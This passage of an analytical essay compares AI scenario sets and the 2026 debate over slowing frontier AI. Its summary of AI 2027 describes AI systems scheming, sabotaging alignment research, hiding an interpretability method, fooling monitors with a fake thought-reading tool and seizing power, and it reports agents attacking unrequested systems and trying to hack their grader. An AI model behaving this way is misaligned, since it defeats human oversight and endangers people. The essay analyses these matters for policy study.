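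| Barnett and Scher | How governments respond | Moral | States | An acceptable level of risk without an international halt |

The sets omit different outcomes. The 2026 British set leaves out cooperation that fails, which has its own ending in Özcan and colleagues' set. That set leaves out a successful slowdown by one country alone, which is one of the two endings of *AI 2027*.

### Cooperation as an axis

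When cooperation is an axis, each scenario's position on it is separate from its position on safety. The Office scored its 2026 scenarios from 1 to 5. Its security score covers both control over AI and protection against misuse.

| Scenario | Capability | Security | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 1 |
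| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 1 |

"Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" have equally capable AI and are at opposite ends of the cooperation scale, yet they differ by only one point on security. "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off" have the same cooperation score, but "Take-Off" has much more capable AI and scores three points lower on security. The scores alone suggest that faster progress matters more for safety than a lack of cooperation. In the narrative for "Take-Off", however, the cause is an arms race, in which officials dismiss warnings about the AI because they fear losing to China.

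The lowest cooperation score covers two different situations. In "Take-Off" it means an arms race as tense as the Cold War. In "Transformation Economy" it mostly describes countries such as the UK that depend on two American companies and have little bargaining power. Such dependence needn't make anyone cut corners on safety.

"Augmented Growth" has the top marks for both cooperation and security, but it also describes only limited cooperation. The EU and the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) share safety standards. Compliance elsewhere is partial, and there is growing suspicion that some nations are cheating. AI progress remains rapid, so the scenario doesn't support the case for a US–China treaty to slow AI.

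The Office defined the top of the axis as a world where strategic competition persists but nations agree on shared standards. Every scenario therefore had to include competition, and the report's "key finding" that global competition will continue partly follows from this definition. Elsewhere the report lists universal support for safety standards as an example of a shock, something officials don't expect but should prepare for.

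The correlation between the cooperation and security scores rose from about 0.2 in the Office's 2023 scenario set to about 0.7 in the 2026 revision. Without "Augmented Growth", the 2026 figure would be 0.4. The Office added that scenario to balance risks with opportunities. In 2023 it had deliberately left out all largely favourable futures so that every scenario would give officials a problem to solve. The correlation therefore reflects which scenarios the writers chose to include and should not be treated as a finding about AI.

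The number of scenarios of each kind is no more meaningful than the correlation. The five axes used in 2023 allowed 32 combinations of extremes. The team removed those it found implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. Experts voting for variety will tend to pick an unusual future over a second likely one. The Office excluded likelihoods from the scope of its 2026 report, so having five scenarios does not mean that each has a 20% chance.

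The scenarios also exclude any new UK government policy, so that officials can test policies against them. The 2023 report, though, calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

### Cooperation as a branch

When a scenario branches, its two endings can be compared more closely because both follow from the same events. In Özcan and colleagues' "Diplomacy", an AI agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers in late 2027 and steals about $140,000 before its makers shut the copies down. At a summit that follows, countries pool money for safety research. In early 2029 the United States and China agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, although both continue to develop them internally. The story splits into its two endings after this agreement.

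In "Licensed Utopia", researchers find a way in October 2029 to detect deception inside an AI system. Six months later they have a method that keeps advanced systems from scheming against their makers. The powers negotiate a treaty only after that, and it allows companies to build advanced AI under licence. In "Unstable Pause", most advanced systems stop reasoning in text that people can read, and the release ban prevents outside researchers from studying the systems they are trying to make safe. In 2031 a new American president approves a limited trial of AI scientists, and China announces its own within days.

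Cooperation holds in one ending and fails in the other, but the technology also differs, so cooperation may not fully explain the different outcomes. One ending has a breakthrough in reading AI systems, while in the other they become harder to read. If that lucky breakthrough had come in "Unstable Pause", the agreement between the two countries might have been good enough. Isolating the effect of cooperation would require endings with the same science that differ only in what governments did.

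A branch shows what its authors think could follow from a given opening, but not how likely that opening is. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios and decided against it. Its estimates of training compute do assume the same initial growth rate in both "Diplomacy" and "Arms Race", a factor of 3.25 a year before any special events.

Outside advice can also change which endings a scenario set includes. The centre's team first assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some of its advisers thought a long, tense stand-off was also possible. The published "Arms Race" therefore has two endings, "Hot War" and "Multipolar World", and the second includes a truce with international auditors in data centres. Without that advice, the set would have shown an AI arms race ending only in war.

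According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a guide to the set, each of its five scenarios has two endings. In "Take-off", both endings follow from the same race, in which governments support their leading companies and put off safety work from the beginning. One ending has an economy of plenty and "machine-led governance", while in the other the AI systems were only pretending to serve humanity. The race therefore can't explain the difference between the two endings.

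### Cooperation as the moral

Barnett and Scher use their four scenarios to recommend an international off switch and halt. They judge that the other three paths carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, and readers can check their reasons. But that judgment is a conclusion of their argument, so it can't also be evidence for it.

Readers cannot tell from an ending meant as a warning how likely the writer thinks it is. Someone who thinks a disaster has a 5% chance of happening and someone who thinks the chance is 80% may both have good reason to describe it in detail, and they could write the same ending. A hopeful ending may likewise describe what the writer expects or only what they would like.

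A moral can also simplify the story before it. "Unstable Pause" ends with the line "Caution has yielded—once again—to great-power competition." Competition does play a part, since the head of the leading AI company tells the president that the country must stay ahead of China. But the line leaves out the new training methods that made AI harder to understand and the release ban that locked out safety researchers. Both had weakened the pause before the president changed course. Someone who remembered only the last line might recommend a firmer ban on releases, which could shut out safety researchers even further.

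Missing endings are just as hard to interpret, because a reader who sees only the finished stories can't tell whether a future was left out as unrealistic or for some other reason. The Centre for Future Generations said it left out futures with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse to concentrate on cases where policymakers would have something to decide, not because it considered them unlikely. It also left out an arms race in which AI doesn't greatly speed up AI research, but it did so because it thought such a race unrealistic.

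### Do the sets confirm one another?

In the scenario sets, the United States usually leads, China is usually its main rival, and very fast progress goes with neglect of safety. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the teams had worked independently.

Two members of the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, advised the Centre for Future Generations. The centre also cites Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like* as a model for its work, and it generally uses the compute projections in *AI 2027* as an upper limit for its own. If *AI 2027* overestimates how fast chip supplies can grow, the centre's faster scenarios may share the error. The centre's roughly 20 advisers also included one person from RAND and three from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which came out of work with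 the Canadian government's Privy Council Office, is therefore not fully independent of the European centre's scenarios.

The British and European sets also share advisers and sources. Hamish Hobbs and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh advised on both, and the Office's 2026 report cites a paper on AI trajectories that Hobbs led for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Both teams rely on data from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in computing, and on METR's tests of what AI systems can do. The centre also took the Office's earlier use of a similar method as support for its own choice.

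When two teams consult the same people and use the same data, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate judgements would be. The overlap isn't improper, since few people know the subject well. Nor did all the advisers believe the race story. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was one of them, has spent years criticising it.

"Diplomacy", "Augmented Growth" and "The Corked Bottle" share the assumption that serious cooperation between governments follows an AI accident or some other dangerous incident. This is convenient because an accident lets a writer change many governments' minds at once. The British report's appendix makes a more cautious claim, that poor security could mobilise cooperation. In the report's "Open Frontier" scenario, rogue AI systems cause service outages and evade attempts to shut them down, yet the world remains split between American and Chinese spheres of influence. An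 accident might also lead each side to blame the other.

Some scenario writers start with the kind of AI people build and treat competition between countries as secondary. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technologies, published a "Tool AI Pathway" in which powerful systems have little ability to act on their own. It suggests that such tools could provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI. Countries might still compete over these tools, but none would need to win a race to superintelligence to get those benefits.

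Despite their common advisers, the British and European teams disagree about how slow AI progress would affect rivalry. In the European team's "Plateau", talk of an arms race fades once officials decide that AI won't give either side a decisive military edge. In the British team's "Open Frontier", progress is also slow, but tension is high, partly because of cyberattacks and conflict in East Asia. That conflict slows AI by disrupting the supply of chips, so the slowdown results from hostility between the rivals rather than from any agreement.

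## When, and by whom, is the choice between racing and slowing made?

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, ten people choose between racing and slowing at a committee meeting in October 2027. The story shows how a handful of people come to have this choice, what they know when they make it, and how little time they have, whereas most models of a race treat a state or a firm as a single player that knows its options from the start.

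### How the story reaches the vote

The leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors and builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 lets it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. That summer China's leader begins to merge the country's AI work under DeepCent, also fictional, and sends most new chips to a huge data centre at a nuclear power station. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain.

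By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape, copy itself onto hacked servers and avoid detection, though nothing suggests that it would try to. In February Chinese agents use an insider's login to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, in under two hours. The US president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in return, but they do little damage.

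Agent-3 follows in March. It is a better programmer than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. Earlier models reasoned in written English, which researchers could read. Agent-3 instead passes long lists of numbers back to itself, which can carry over 1,000 times more information but mean little to a human reader. By August DeepCent is only two months behind. China approaches American diplomats about arms control without success, because officials in Washington would rather extend their lead.

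In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, whose 300,000 copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. It also rewarded honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, answers that only looked honest were rewarded too. Agent-4 ends up wanting to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it plans to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

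The researchers find three signs that Agent-4 is scheming. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage that work. Tools that scan its internal activity show it thinking about deception and takeover at odd moments. When the team deliberately builds misaligned models as a test, its training methods fail to fix the worst of them. These signs don't prove that Agent-4 is scheming, because the scanning tools give false alarms and the test models show only that the company could miss a scheming AI.

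The safety team wants to freeze Agent-4 and have the older Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders, India, Israel, Russia and China demand a pause. The White House responds with an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the American lead. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and closer monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed.

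### If the committee votes to race

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Some retraining and a change to the model's written rules remove the warning signs but leave the problem in place. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, and gives needlessly confusing explanations when people ask about the research.

OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November. The much weaker Agent-2 does most of the monitoring, because running the later models costs more than running Agent-5. Agent-5 also supplies a fake tool for reading AI systems' thoughts, which gives correct results in every test but reports Agent-5's own thoughts as harmless. DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader, who fears both American power and misalignment, offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we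 are winning?", and the president agrees.

During 2028, Agent-5 becomes the trusted adviser of most senior officials. It warns the American military about terrifying Chinese weapons, while China's AI gives its own side the same warning about America. Both countries build robot factories managed by AI, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. A treaty that the AIs propose in 2029 ends the arms build-up but leaves a misaligned AI in charge. In mid-2030, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

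### If the committee votes to slow down

The other ending also starts with a 6–4 vote, so only two members have to change their minds to reach it. The committee first locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, which forces them to communicate in English. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, giving it about five times as much expertise as before. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past work, and the copies contradict one another. OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read an AI's internal workings and had hidden the method. It then shuts Agent-4 down.

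In November the enlarged team builds Safer-1, which is still misaligned but reasons in English, so anyone who reads its reasoning can see it plotting. The president persuades the heads of the trailing American companies to give up their projects in return for a place in OpenBrain's, and uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry, to transfer most of their chips to OpenBrain. The committee grows to between ten and twenty executives and officials, including the president.

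By December OpenBrain has lost its technical lead because of the pause, but it has five times DeepCent's compute. China wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war to get one. Talks produce nothing, and the United States tightens its export controls.

Over the next few weeks the researchers train one misaligned model after another, read each one's reasoning to see where its goals went wrong, and adjust the training. In January they produce Safer-2, which is aligned. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned too, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it picks an alignment method that it expects to be quick, and the method fails.

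In February, Safer-3 lays out three strategies for the president: hold back, race, or make a deal. The president chooses to race. In April, when OpenBrain is about to build a superintelligence, some of its alignment researchers beg for more time but don't get it, because DeepCent is close behind.

Two AIs negotiate the bargain with China in July 2028. DeepCent's AI secretly admits to the American AI that it cares nothing for China and offers to betray its government for a share of the resources in space. The White House knows about the arrangement, but Chinese leaders think they are signing an ordinary peace treaty. Around 2030 the AIs help protesters bring down the Communist Party without bloodshed, and most countries join a world government that the United States plainly controls.

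### What differs between the endings

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | Goes on to design its successor | Shut down once its lies come to light |
| Alignment researchers | About ten with access to the secret work | Several dozen outsiders join them |
| The AI's reasoning | Unreadable to humans | In English until the team has an aligned model |
| American companies | No merger | Five trailing projects close, and OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50% |
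| China's wish for a mutual slowdown | The US refuses | Talks fail |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| US–China treaty | 2029 | July 2028 |
| Who gains power | Misaligned AIs | A committee of American executives and officials |

The "slowdown" delays superintelligence by about four months. It consolidates American AI under one company, whose extra chips let it work briefly on safety before it resumes racing. China wants to slow down in both endings but gets no agreement to do so in either. Both treaties come after superintelligence exists, when the AIs are already doing the negotiating.

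So we can't use the contrast to judge what cooperation is worth. It doesn't isolate the effect of slowing down either, because several other things change at once. A committee that voted to continue could still have hired outside researchers or merged the companies. If one change matters most, it is probably the return to readable reasoning, since the researchers align Safer-2 by reading the thoughts of its failed predecessors. That change wouldn't need a treaty or even a slowdown. *AI 2027* acknowledges that if the AIs that first automate AI research still think mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story more hopeful.

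A better test of cooperation would be a third ending in which the committee votes to race, as before, but the president accepts China's offer in November. Humans could still plausibly regain control for another month or so. Readers could then ask whether a pause would expose Agent-5 or whether Agent-5 would talk its way through the negotiations.

### Why the good ending needs so much luck

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a scenario, and on comments from more than 100 people. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending, and the one they reached was the race. They added the slowdown later because they also wanted a more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises. According to a footnote, the slowdown was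 harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from "a rather difficult situation".

The two endings therefore make different kinds of claim. The race ending is what the writers thought would most plausibly happen next, while the slowdown ending assumes that humans stay in control and describes the most likely way for that to happen. Because the slowdown ending was written to reach a good result from a bad position, it contains lucky breaks.

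The slowdown ending of AI 2027 includes many lucky breaks. The copies of Agent-4 fail to agree on a story, and rival chief executives hand over their companies without going to court. The researchers solve alignment in about two months, China doesn't attack, and a committee with almost unlimited power allows a mostly fair election. If each of these five breaks independently had a 70% chance, all five would happen about 17% of the time.

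Kokotajlo and his co-authors largely accept the objection that the ending is too lucky, agreeing that it is optimistic about technical alignment and relies on decent people winning power struggles. They say it was never a plan, although they suspect that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI are aiming for something similar. They endorse the decision to slow down but not many of the decisions that follow. They also offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

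Lifland gave a more general defence in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), arguing that vague stories are more likely to come true, but working through a detailed one is useful even if that version is unlikely. The same applies to the race ending, which also depends on some uncertain details. According to the scenario's footnotes, Agent-4 might care about people to some extent, which could spare them, and it is "very plausible" that nobody would catch the scheming. In that case the committee would have no warning signs to vote on, and the company would race by default.

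### Five questions about any branch point

Other scenarios put the choice in other hands and at other times. These five questions help to compare them:

1. Who decides?
2. What evidence do they have?
3. How large is their lead?
4. How late is it, compared with the arrival of superintelligence?
5. Can they reverse the choice if it turns out to be wrong?

In *AI 2040*, a US president faces the choice around 2028–2029. According to Axios, the *AI 2040* plan would spread power across more companies and countries, whereas the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* concentrates it.

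| | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Ten company leaders and officials | A US president, who also needs China to agree |
| Evidence | Suggestive signs that one particular AI is scheming | The behaviour of systems short of superintelligence, and forecasts about their successors |
| Lead | Two months | Less important, because the rival slows down too |
| How late | Two months before superintelligence | One or two years before superintelligence would otherwise arrive |
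| Reversible? | Slowing is, but racing is only for about two months | Either country could abandon the slowdown at any time before 2040 |

One reason to slow down in *AI 2027* is that slowing is easier to reverse than racing. If the committee slows down and the alarm proves false, it can start racing again, as the president does in February. If it races and the alarm was real, it has until about the end of December to find out. But the months lost to a slowdown can't be recovered. OpenBrain loses its technical lead within about two months of the vote and regains it only because it has taken over its competitors' chips.

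The president in *AI 2040* has the opposite problem. The president can put off racing, but a slowdown that lasts until 2040 has to continue through the US presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, and each new president could end it.

### What changes if the choice comes earlier or later

American leaders would have had more options if they had faced the choice in February 2027, just after the theft of Agent-2. The models still reasoned in English, diplomats had most of a year to negotiate, and a month's delay would have done little harm. The president did consider nationalising OpenBrain that month, but advisers from the technology industry argued against it. But the evidence was much weaker then. It showed that Agent-2 might be able to escape, with no sign that it would try.

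In the story, the evidence improves until October and then gets worse, so waiting any longer reduces the options without adding knowledge. By November Agent-5 can identify which findings would make the committee stop, and it ensures that none appear. The best period for deciding is therefore short, and the people deciding have no way of knowing how soon it will end.

The same delay also gives up more progress as research speeds up. In early 2026, with AI making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, a two-month lead equals about three months of ordinary progress. By the autumn of 2027 the multiplier has risen from 25 to 50, so the same lead equals four to eight years. Leaders who would have given up a two-month lead in 2026 might refuse in 2027.

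Fewer people can take part in the choice as time passes. Only about 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do, and ten of those staff work on alignment. Voters, Congress and allied governments learn about Agent-4 from a newspaper in the month of the vote. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think Congress and the courts would by then be too slow, divided and badly informed to stop the company. That leaves the choice to the people running the project, who have the most to lose from slowing it down.

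Leaders who slow down before the danger is visible also face drawbacks, because they must keep the slowdown going for longer, with less evidence to show a sceptical public and more time for a rival to catch up. A government could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance which test results would trigger a pause, so that officials don't have to argue over ambiguous evidence while a competitor is two months behind.

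### How accurate has *AI 2027* been?

AI 2027 gives dates and numbers, so people can check it. At publication, it gave 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, but its authors' median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. It expressed much more confidence in the part up to the end of 2026, which mostly extends existing trends, than in the rest. It said the final rise in AI capabilities during 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

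AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the quantities it measured were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) found that the pace had risen to between 70% and 90% by August, depending on the measures and how they were combined. At 75% of the predicted pace, AI that a company would prefer to its human programmers would arrive in mid-2027, a few months later than in the AI 2027 scenario.

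The writers gave these marks to their own work, but forecasters at FutureSearch have also been impressed. They had studied the team's models in 2025 and expected slower progress, but found a year later that many specific predictions were close to what had happened.

The political predictions were less accurate. The AI Futures Project called the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate, but considered the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. As far as the group could tell, China hadn't merged its AI companies or made computing power an overriding priority. China's estimated distance from the frontier was about seven months, close to the predicted six. The group's largest error was about public opinion, since the survey it used to track how much Americans worry about AI showed no increase.

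Both misses affect the branch point. In the story, DeepCent closes the gap to within two months because China has pooled its chips and stolen Agent-2. If neither happens, an American committee might have about seven months to spare, and the strongest argument against slowing down would be much weaker. But public anger also helps persuade the committee to slow down, and there will be less of that pressure if voters are less concerned than the story assumes.

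The group's forecasts have also changed substantially. Its members pushed their dates back during 2025, but in April 2026 AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest change came on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to a new estimate from METR. METR thought Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. That would mean AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which puts this part of the story five months ahead of schedule.

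METR's estimate is rough, and METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.5 times. The August figure averaged several measures, including some that had fallen well short, so the overall pace can also be behind the story's while this measure is ahead.

All the forecasters in the November update now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo had expected it soonest, with a 50% chance before 2029. In *AI 2027* it arrives in August 2027, two months before the vote.

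This forecast assumes that the people in charge keep racing and nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. If it is right, the choice between racing and slowing may come sooner than *AI 2040* supposes. A president who first considered a slowdown in 2028 or 2029 could be deciding a year or more after AI had taken over AI research, with less time left than the plan allows.

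## Are the competitors companies or states?

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent is also America's lead over China, because no other American company is close. In reality, several American companies build frontier AI, so one of them can drop from first place to third without the country losing its lead over China. Critics of the race frame argue that it merges companies' competition for customers, staff and investment with states' competition for power and security.

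In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) explains the speed of AI development by competition between companies alone, describing them as being in "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". If that is right, AI would be moving fast even if China had no AI industry.

### How the two contests differ

A company that loses may go bankrupt, but its staff can work for the winner. John Schulman, for example, co-founded OpenAI, moved to Anthropic and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. A state that loses, by contrast, may fear for its survival. Enmity, in the sense used in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, should therefore be lower between companies than between states, but there are more companies. If no team knows anyone's capability, these two differences can cancel out, so that six companies with an enmity of 0.3 would take the same precautions as two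 states with an enmity of 0.9.

Companies also work to shorter deadlines than states. Investors expect results every quarter, and in September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to go public. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI had postponed its own share sale while it worked on safety. American presidents face voters every four years, and China's government makes five-year plans.

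Rival companies know more about each other than rival governments do. A company can test a rival's model the day it is released and hire the people who built it, while governments rely on spies and satellites. An American court can also order an American company to hand over its records, but it has no such power over the Chinese government.

The biggest practical difference between a race among companies and one among states is in how it can be restrained. Regulation and industry standards can restrain companies in one country, but an agreement among them to slow down may break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back devices that reduced pollution. Companies that agreed to hold back AI would have a better motive, but a court might still ask who gained from the agreement. Two governments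 could sign the same agreement without breaking antitrust law.

American law allows exceptions to antitrust rules. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor an agreement between companies and give them a defence against antitrust suits, as it did for medical supplies during the pandemic. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI companies' request for an exemption a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks.

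States constrain each other with treaties, export controls and sanctions. In July 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened to sanction Chinese companies that make AI models (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). None of these tools stops two companies in San Francisco from racing each other. Even a treaty with China would need an American law to make the companies obey it.

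### The call to slow down in September 2026

That September's argument began with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The signatories thought companies might be close to automating AI research. They wrote that "each company—and country" was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so they had both contests in mind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, though they didn't ask for a slowdown itself. Schulman added that laboratories should start designing such tools voluntarily before the government got involved,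 which would mean beginning with the contest between companies.

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities.

Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. An extra year or two for alignment work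 could greatly reduce the danger.

The plan had three steps, which separate the contests more clearly than most proposals do:

1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
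3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. According to ABC News, Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses would be easiest, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself much harder.

Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei again treats the two contests as one, writing that pacing could give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". An agreement among all the leading American companies could preserve their ranking, so none need lose commercially. But it would reduce the country's lead unless China slowed down too or something else held China back. Amodei therefore also wants tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

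Sam Altman of OpenAI called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised to do the same. He welcomed federal standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption, so his reply concerned action by companies. Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei, and so did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Axios. Their support makes a deal between companies more plausible, but none of them can make commitments on China's behalf.

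Karpf objected that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and should not be the one to set the pace. A leading company does have a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down, even if its fears are sincere.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted Congress to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later he told reporters that the companies "can self-regulate" and should slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium would lose America's edge over China (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). He treated the companies' speed as their own decision, but used the competition between states as a reason to rule out a law. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if slowing down would lose the edge to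 China, it would do so whether Congress or the companies chose it. They make more sense if Johnson expected the companies not to slow down much.

Bessent kept the contest between states and the contest between companies further apart. Days before Amodei's essay, the Treasury secretary said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). Later in September he told the AI companies that "we cannot absolve you of responsibility" for the risks they create (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). In October he repeated that the companies must take responsibility for their risks, and said the United States would propose a system through which it and China could warn each other of AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

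President Trump dismissed the alarm and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted three Chinese experts who thought the American camps shared one aim, to stay ahead of China. The article appeared in the Global Times, a newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party's *People's Daily*. Ma Jihua, who studies the telecoms industry, said that American companies wanted to put pressure on China. Ma also predicted that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running", which describes a prisoner's dilemma among companies. Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, saw a commercial motive too, calling the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't produced an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, spoke only about states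 and blamed an American habit of assuming that others would do to America what it would do to them.

All three experts work on trade or telecoms, and a party newspaper chose them, so they tell us little about what Chinese leaders think of superintelligence. The Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised fear-mongering and "vicious competition" without saying whether China would consider slowing down. Ma's prediction also looks less certain since November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation for all frontier developers and announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model.

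The proposals from these months, together with one scenario, fill all four combinations of the two contests:

| | States are rivals | States cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies compete** | AI Futures Project's three-company scenario, early 2027: three American companies are a month apart, and China steals the leader's model. | Bessent's proposal: the US and China warn each other of AI emergencies, while companies carry on competing. |
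| **Companies coordinate** | Amodei's second step, with export controls: companies in democracies limit their speed, while the US tries to hold China back. | The employees' letter: an international effort develops tools to pace all frontier developers together. |

The top right and bottom left cells don't fit well on a single axis from race to cooperation. Bessent's warning system would be real cooperation between governments, but it wouldn't slow anybody down. An agreement among American companies could make AI safer in the United States and still look to Beijing like an attempt to keep China behind.

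### How each contest feeds the other

American companies that oppose safety rules can point to China, as Andreessen Horowitz did in California in 2024. The same reasoning also persuades politicians without any prompting from companies, as Johnson's argument shows.

Governments also use competition between companies to speed up AI development. Bessent told Congress in September that America needed more open-source models to push back against China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). More competition among American developers to publish their best work might well help against China. It would also make an agreement to slow down harder to reach, because more companies would have to join.

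The pressure also comes from China's companies. A JPMorgan analysis that Qi quotes found that models released in summer 2026 by Moonshot AI and Z.ai, both Chinese, came close to the best American ones and were free to download. American developers have to respond in order to keep their customers, and American officials treat the same releases as evidence that the country's lead is shrinking.

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu writes the low-level code that makes AI models run fast, and expects AI to match that work within a year. Liu carries on because, if one researcher held back, "other companies' models would develop all the same". Liu mentions no order from the state, but distrusts Anthropic and doesn't want it to control the most advanced AI. One employee can't speak for an industry, and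 Liu admits to leaving things out because of the censors. Still, the post shows how a commercial rivalry can become political for the people involved.

Company heads have also become part of diplomacy. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) notes reports that Altman would attend a state dinner for Xi Jinping, while Amodei had told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

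All this assumes that a company's lead gives its country power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in a model would become military domination. Factories, energy, engineers and alliances matter too. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh them all, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that America would still control it. Until somebody explains how a lead in AI would become national power, a company's two-month lead over other companies isn't evidence that its country has gained any.

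### What changes when three companies are a month apart

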